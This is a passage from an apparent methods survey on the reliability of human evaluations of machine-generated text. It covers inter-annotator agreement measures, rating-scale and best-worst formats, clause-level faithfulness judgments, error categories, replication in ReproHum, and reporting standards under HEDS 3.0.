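It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the training. The students also had more education than many crowd workers, probably felt more accountable to the researchers, and spent about two minutes on each explanation. The test raises agreement by excluding people who misunderstand the task, but it can also exclude people who understand it and have a different idea of a good explanation. To separate the effect of the training from that of the test, researchers could train everyone and then have those who passed and those who failed rate the same items.

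Agreement still varied after the training. Alpha was 0.74 for explanations of the logical relation between two sentences, 0.68 for explanations of implicit hate and 0.67 for justifications of verdicts on political claims. Huang and colleagues suggest that raters' different backgrounds explain the figure for hate. Many of those scores lay in a narrow range, between 4 and 7, which may also have lowered alpha.

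Better instructions can also improve agreement, as MEMERAG's flow chart probably did. Elangovan and colleagues describe a procedure in which workers first look for ambiguous cases. Even "Is there a dog in this image?" has some, such as toy dogs, half-hidden dogs and wolves. A few of these cases are then added to the instructions, with labels, before the main work begins. In OmniScore-Bench, an example like the Eastmere summary, with its invented £2 million, could have shown annotators whether one unsupported figure is a major error.

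### Fewer or more points

A scale with fewer points produces more exact matches, but many of them may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues merged the seven points of their scale into "low" and "high" and measured how well ChatGPT's labels matched people's using an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. For the clarity of explanations of hate, F1 was 0.95, but the baseline scored 0.96, so the high score is no evidence that ChatGPT could tell clear explanations from unclear ones. For the informativeness of logical explanations, F1 was 0.88, while the baseline scored only 0.60.

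Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, tested a rating scale with more points and a different kind of task. Crowd workers judged how faithful four systems' summaries were to 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DailyMail, where summaries typically have three sentences, and XSum, where they have one. Three workers judged each summary in each format.

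Two of the formats were rating scales, one with five points and one with ten. In the third, called best-worst scaling, workers saw all four summaries of an article and picked the most and least faithful. In the fourth, they also rated the gap between those two summaries on a three-point scale.

The table gives alpha for individual summaries and split-half reliability for the systems. The researchers calculated split-half reliability by dividing the annotations into two groups and correlating the results.

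| Format | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten points | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with size of gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Alpha was higher on the ten-point scale than on the five-point scale in both collections, although exact agreement was lower. Workers gave different scores to 88% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries on the five-point scale and to 96% on the ten-point scale. More points give annotators more ways to differ slightly, so a researcher who compared only exact matches would have chosen the five-point scale, despite its lower alpha.

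### Choosing the best and the worst

Best-worst scaling helped most on CNN/DailyMail, where the four systems' averages on the five-point scale were all between 3.86 and 4.02. Workers who would have given several summaries a 4 or a 5 had to choose between them. Workers also tended to use different parts of the rating scale, a problem that best-worst scaling avoids. On average, two workers' score ranges overlapped by 67% on CNN/DailyMail and 88% on XSum.

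On XSum, the ordinary five-point scale and best-worst scaling both had a split-half reliability of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because only four systems were compared. One averaged 2.79 and the other three between 3.29 and 3.43, so the two halves of the annotations could correlate highly just because both put the same system last.

Forced choices measure faithfulness poorly when most summaries contain no errors. A worker who finds nothing wrong with any of the four summaries must still pick a worst one, and may choose the one with the clumsiest prose.

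Best-worst scaling can need fewer annotations than rating scales. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, note that picking the best and worst of four items settles five of the six comparisons between them, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. In their study of how positive or negative words and phrases are, three best-worst annotations per term were as reliable as ten ratings per term. The method may save less work on summaries, because a worker has to check four summaries against an article for each annotation.

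The choice of evaluation method may matter less when the systems differ a lot. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, had 20 people judge the same eight texts by four language models. Each group of five used a different method: direct ratings, yes-or-no questions, best-worst choices or comparisons of every pair. GPT-4 came first overall and Mistral last with all four methods. The middle two models swapped places in the pairwise comparisons, but with five people per group, this may have been due to the people rather than the method. Comparing all 28 pairs took an average of 61 minutes, against 26 for direct ratings, and some participants started skimming.

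### Judging clauses instead of whole summaries

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating the faithfulness of 120 summaries, which averaged more than 200 words. In the first, three annotators scored each summary as a whole. In the second, three annotators judged whether each clause or similar unit was faithful, and the summary's score was the percentage of faithful units. The table shows how far the annotators' scores typically spread around their average, in points out of 100.

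| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Krishna and colleagues recommend clause-level judgements for long summaries because they are less subjective. But the spread would shrink even if people judged clauses carelessly, because averaging many judgements cancels out random errors. A summary of this length has about 20 clauses. If each annotator wrongly rejects 10% of the clauses in a faithful summary at random, the typical spread of their scores is

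√(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points out of 100, about the same as for the stories. Two such annotators could both give the summary 90% after rejecting completely different clauses.

A further test suggests that averaging explains much of the gain. When Krishna and colleagues used only half the clauses, the spread grew by 30–40%, close to the 41% that independent random errors would produce. For the biomedical papers, whole-summary scores were more consistent than clause-level scores once annotators judged 30% of the clauses or fewer. Short summaries should therefore benefit much less from clause-level judgments, because an XSum summary has only two or three clauses and the XL-Sum summaries in OmniScore-Bench aren't much longer.

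A smaller spread is still useful, whatever its cause. For the biomedical papers, clause-level scores reduced the average uncertainty in the correlation between automatic metrics and human ratings from 0.35 to 0.15. Clause-level and whole-summary scores ranked the systems in the same order. The comparison for the stories is less controlled, because the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study with different annotators.

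Every clause also counts equally. A summary of a murder mystery that names the wrong murderer once in 20 clauses would score 95%.

### Agreement depends on the kind of error

Annotators can also mark errors and sort them into categories, as in MQM. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) used this method on 240 texts that four systems generated from structured data, such as weather forecasts and phone specifications. Three researchers from the project marked incorrect facts, claims the data couldn't confirm or refute, misleading wording, and other problems such as bad grammar or irrelevant remarks. The table gives their agreement (alpha) on which words to mark, the number of errors in each text, and each system's average number of errors.

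| Kind of error | Words marked | Errors per text | Average per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| All errors | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Agreement on incorrect facts, which Song and colleagues describe as high, was high only for the system averages. For individual texts, annotators agreed about as closely on uncheckable claims as on incorrect facts.

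Averaging increased agreement on incorrect facts but not on uncheckable claims, possibly because it cancels occasional slips but not consistent differences in standards. If one annotator always accepts "a popular phone" as harmless and another always marks it as uncheckable, averaging over 60 texts will not reduce their disagreement. The systems may also have differed less in how many uncheckable claims they made, which would lower alpha too.

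Agreement on misleading wording was at chance level throughout. One of the paper's examples is "used to be", which can suggest a change that isn't in the data. Annotators have to guess what a reader will infer from such wording, whereas they can check a temperature against the data. Misleading wording was also rare (GPT-5.1 marked only 35 cases in the 240 texts), which makes a low alpha more likely. AI judges disagreed about it as well, with GPT-5.1 marking seven misleading passages in the weather reports and Gemini 2.5 Pro marking 57.

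A single faithfulness score combines all these judgements. In OmniScore-Bench, the anchor for a score of 2 includes misleading content, so two annotators can agree on every fact in a summary and still score it differently.

### When agreement rises but measurement doesn't improve

Researchers can raise agreement by dropping the items annotators dispute, as in the ITEM collection of Indian-language texts. An automatic evaluator will probably also score better on the remaining items, because the ones people found hard are gone.

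**Discussing cases before scoring** can have a similar effect. Suppose annotators A and B privately agree to deduct two points for any invented figure. Their faithfulness scores for the Eastmere summary will match, but a new pair of annotators, unaware of the rule, might settle on one point. If the researchers add the rule to the written guidelines, other people can follow it and readers can judge whether it makes sense.

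**Showing annotators a model's answer** raises agreement if they tend to accept it, as some judges probably did in the citation study by Thakur and colleagues. Highlighting relevant passages seems less risky, since it shows annotators where to look without telling them what to conclude. Krishna and colleagues tested highlights on 100 clauses from story summaries, half of which they had made false. Annotators were right about 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.71 without highlights and at most 0.64 with them. Highlights mainly helped annotators work faster at the start. The first five clauses took 116 seconds per clause without highlights, 85 with automatic highlights and 60 with highlights that the researchers had chosen by hand, but the advantage faded as annotators got to know the story.

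**Narrowing the criterion** can make a task easier by leaving out the difficult judgments. Annotators would agree almost perfectly if faithfulness meant only that every name and number in the summary appears in the article. But a summary claiming that cyclists can't cross the Eastmere bridge during the repairs would then pass even if the article didn't support it. Judging informativeness against a list of key facts narrows that criterion in a similar way.

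These methods aren't necessarily wrong, but higher agreement alone doesn't justify them. If a change improves the measurement, annotators should also find more of the errors researchers planted, or a new group with the same written instructions should give similar scores.

### Disagreement as information

Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* that disagreement should not always be treated as error, because even careful annotators may disagree when a text is ambiguous, an assumption is unstated or an item is hard. They want researchers to publish low agreement figures, and reviewers to accept them if the study included checks such as a pilot or comprehension questions.

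This argument is strongest for clarity and informativeness. If engineers find a summary clear and other readers find it baffling, a developer would learn more from the two groups' separate scores than from their average. The argument is much weaker for whether the Eastmere article mentions £2 million, because an annotator who thinks it does has misread it. It is between the two for how much an invented figure matters, since careful readers can reasonably weigh the same error differently.

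Having annotators repeat their ratings helps separate real differences of opinion from noise. Tang and colleagues had 43 workers repeat 860 judgements after a week, and scores on the five-point scale changed by an average of 0.92 points. So a one-point gap between two people is weak evidence that they disagree. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. They also report that ratings in the middle of a scale tend to be less stable than extreme ones.

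If two annotators score the same items differently and each repeats their own scores a week later, the disagreement is more likely to reflect their standards or needs. Researchers can preserve this information by publishing every annotator's scores, with anonymous labels that show which scores came from the same person.

### Errors that fluent and assertive writing hides

Annotators can also agree because they all make the same mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error in 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer.

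As an attention check, some workers saw a response that the same model had written for a different request. These responses were irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in them. Their low opinion of a response seems to have affected judgements that should have been independent of it, which is direct evidence of a halo effect. This happened even though workers answered separate yes-or-no questions instead of using a rating scale.

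In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make language models sound either authoritative or hesitant. They compared the crowd workers' answers with their own careful annotations of 300 examples for each kind of error. The workers generally missed factual errors and misstatements of what was in the request, and missed more of them when the text was assertive.

Hesitant texts had the opposite effect. The workers reported more factual errors in them than in texts written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. Hesitant texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations aren't completely unbiased, because they knew what the experiment was testing and may have checked confident claims more strictly.

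Scores for overall quality are even less likely to reveal factual errors. A separate group of workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the scores. Refusals had the largest effect, while factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller effects. More assertive texts also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although this may be because better texts sound more assertive.

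Researchers could test more directly whether a confident tone hides errors by putting the same false claim in an assertive and a hesitant version of a text, then showing each version to different annotators. If fewer annotators notice the error in the assertive version, the tone is affecting their judgement.

### Repeating a human evaluation

In the ReproHum project, research groups repeat published human evaluations with new annotators, which can show whether a result depends on the original ones. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated part of a 2020 study of explanations for fact-checkers' verdicts. For each of 40 claims, three people ranked one human-written explanation and two machine-written ones by coverage, meaning how well they included the important points. One machine-written explanation came from a system trained to explain and predict verdicts at the same time,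 and the other from a system trained only to explain them.

Alpha was 0.26 in the original study, 0.27 for the 40 claims that Loakman and Lin reused, and 0.35 for the new annotators. Despite this low agreement, both groups ranked the three sources of explanations in the same order. The human-written explanations had the best average rank (1.47 originally and 1.58 in the repetition), followed by the system trained on both tasks (1.69 and 1.83) and the other system (1.88 and 2.03). All six annotators preferred the system trained on both tasks to the other system, though one of the new annotators did so by only 0.03 of a rank. Another new annotator preferred the system trained on both tasks even to the human-written explanations.

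The two groups' average ranks for individual explanations correlated at 0.54. This is about what their low alphas would predict. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three annotators has a reliability of roughly 0.53 in the original group and 0.62 in the new one, so two groups with the same standards should correlate at about

√(0.53 × 0.62) ≈ 0.57

The new annotators therefore seem to have disagreed with the original ones no more than members of each group disagreed with each other. Both groups had fact-checking experience, so crowd workers might have produced a different result.

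This was only one criterion from one study, and most studies don't give enough detail to be repeated. Elangovan and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of human evaluations are repeatable.

### What studies leave out

Schmidtová and colleagues examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination (unsupported or false content in generated text) from papers published between 2019 and 2024. Guidelines were missing for 18, and only six included examples for annotators. About two thirds didn't explain how the researchers checked annotation quality. For 11 papers, Schmidtová and colleagues couldn't determine what annotators had compared the text with, so readers can't tell whether "hallucination" meant unsupported or false.

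According to the survey's text, 27 evaluations reported no agreement. Its chart shows only 20 without an agreement measure, perhaps because the other seven named a measure but gave no result. Of the 37 that reported agreement, Schmidtová and colleagues classified 20 results as high, 15 as medium and two as low. They suspect that researchers often leave out low figures, in part because reviewers might reject the paper. If so, published figures make human evaluation look more consistent than it is. Schmidtová and colleagues also didn't measure their own agreement when they classified the papers, although two of them rechecked every entry.

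Only one of the evaluations came with a completed Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a standard form for describing such studies. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *HEDS 3.0*, recommend filling it in before the experiment starts and updating it afterwards if anything changes. The form has a separate set of questions for each criterion. The answers that matter most for interpreting agreement are these:

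| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many texts annotators rated, and how the researchers chose them | Alpha is usually higher when the texts vary more in quality |
| How many annotators took part, how the researchers recruited them, and whether any were researchers on the project | Two people's habits can look like a property of the task |
| Training, practice and tests | They can change agreement, and other researchers need them to repeat the study |
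| The exact name, definition and question for each criterion | The same name can refer to different qualities |
| The scale and everything annotators could see while scoring | A source text, a competing output or a model's suggestion can change the scores |
| Rules for excluding annotators or scores | Exclusions can raise agreement |
| How the researchers combined the scores | An average can hide a disagreement |
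| The agreement measure and its value for each criterion | Figures from different measures aren't comparable |
| How closely annotators matched their own earlier scores | It helps to separate changing judgements from lasting differences of opinion |

The last item is new in version 3.0. HEDS has no separate questions about whether annotators discussed items with each other, whether the agreement figure includes scores that the researchers later excluded, or how the scores were distributed. A report should include all three.

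A short statement can cover most of this. An invented study might report:

Twelve native speakers took part after a one-hour training session, and two of them scored each summary without discussing it. They saw the full article and no AI suggestions. For faithfulness, r\*wg was 0.86 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49. We calculated both before excluding any scores. Three quarters of the scores were 4s or 5s. We publish the guidelines and every individual score.
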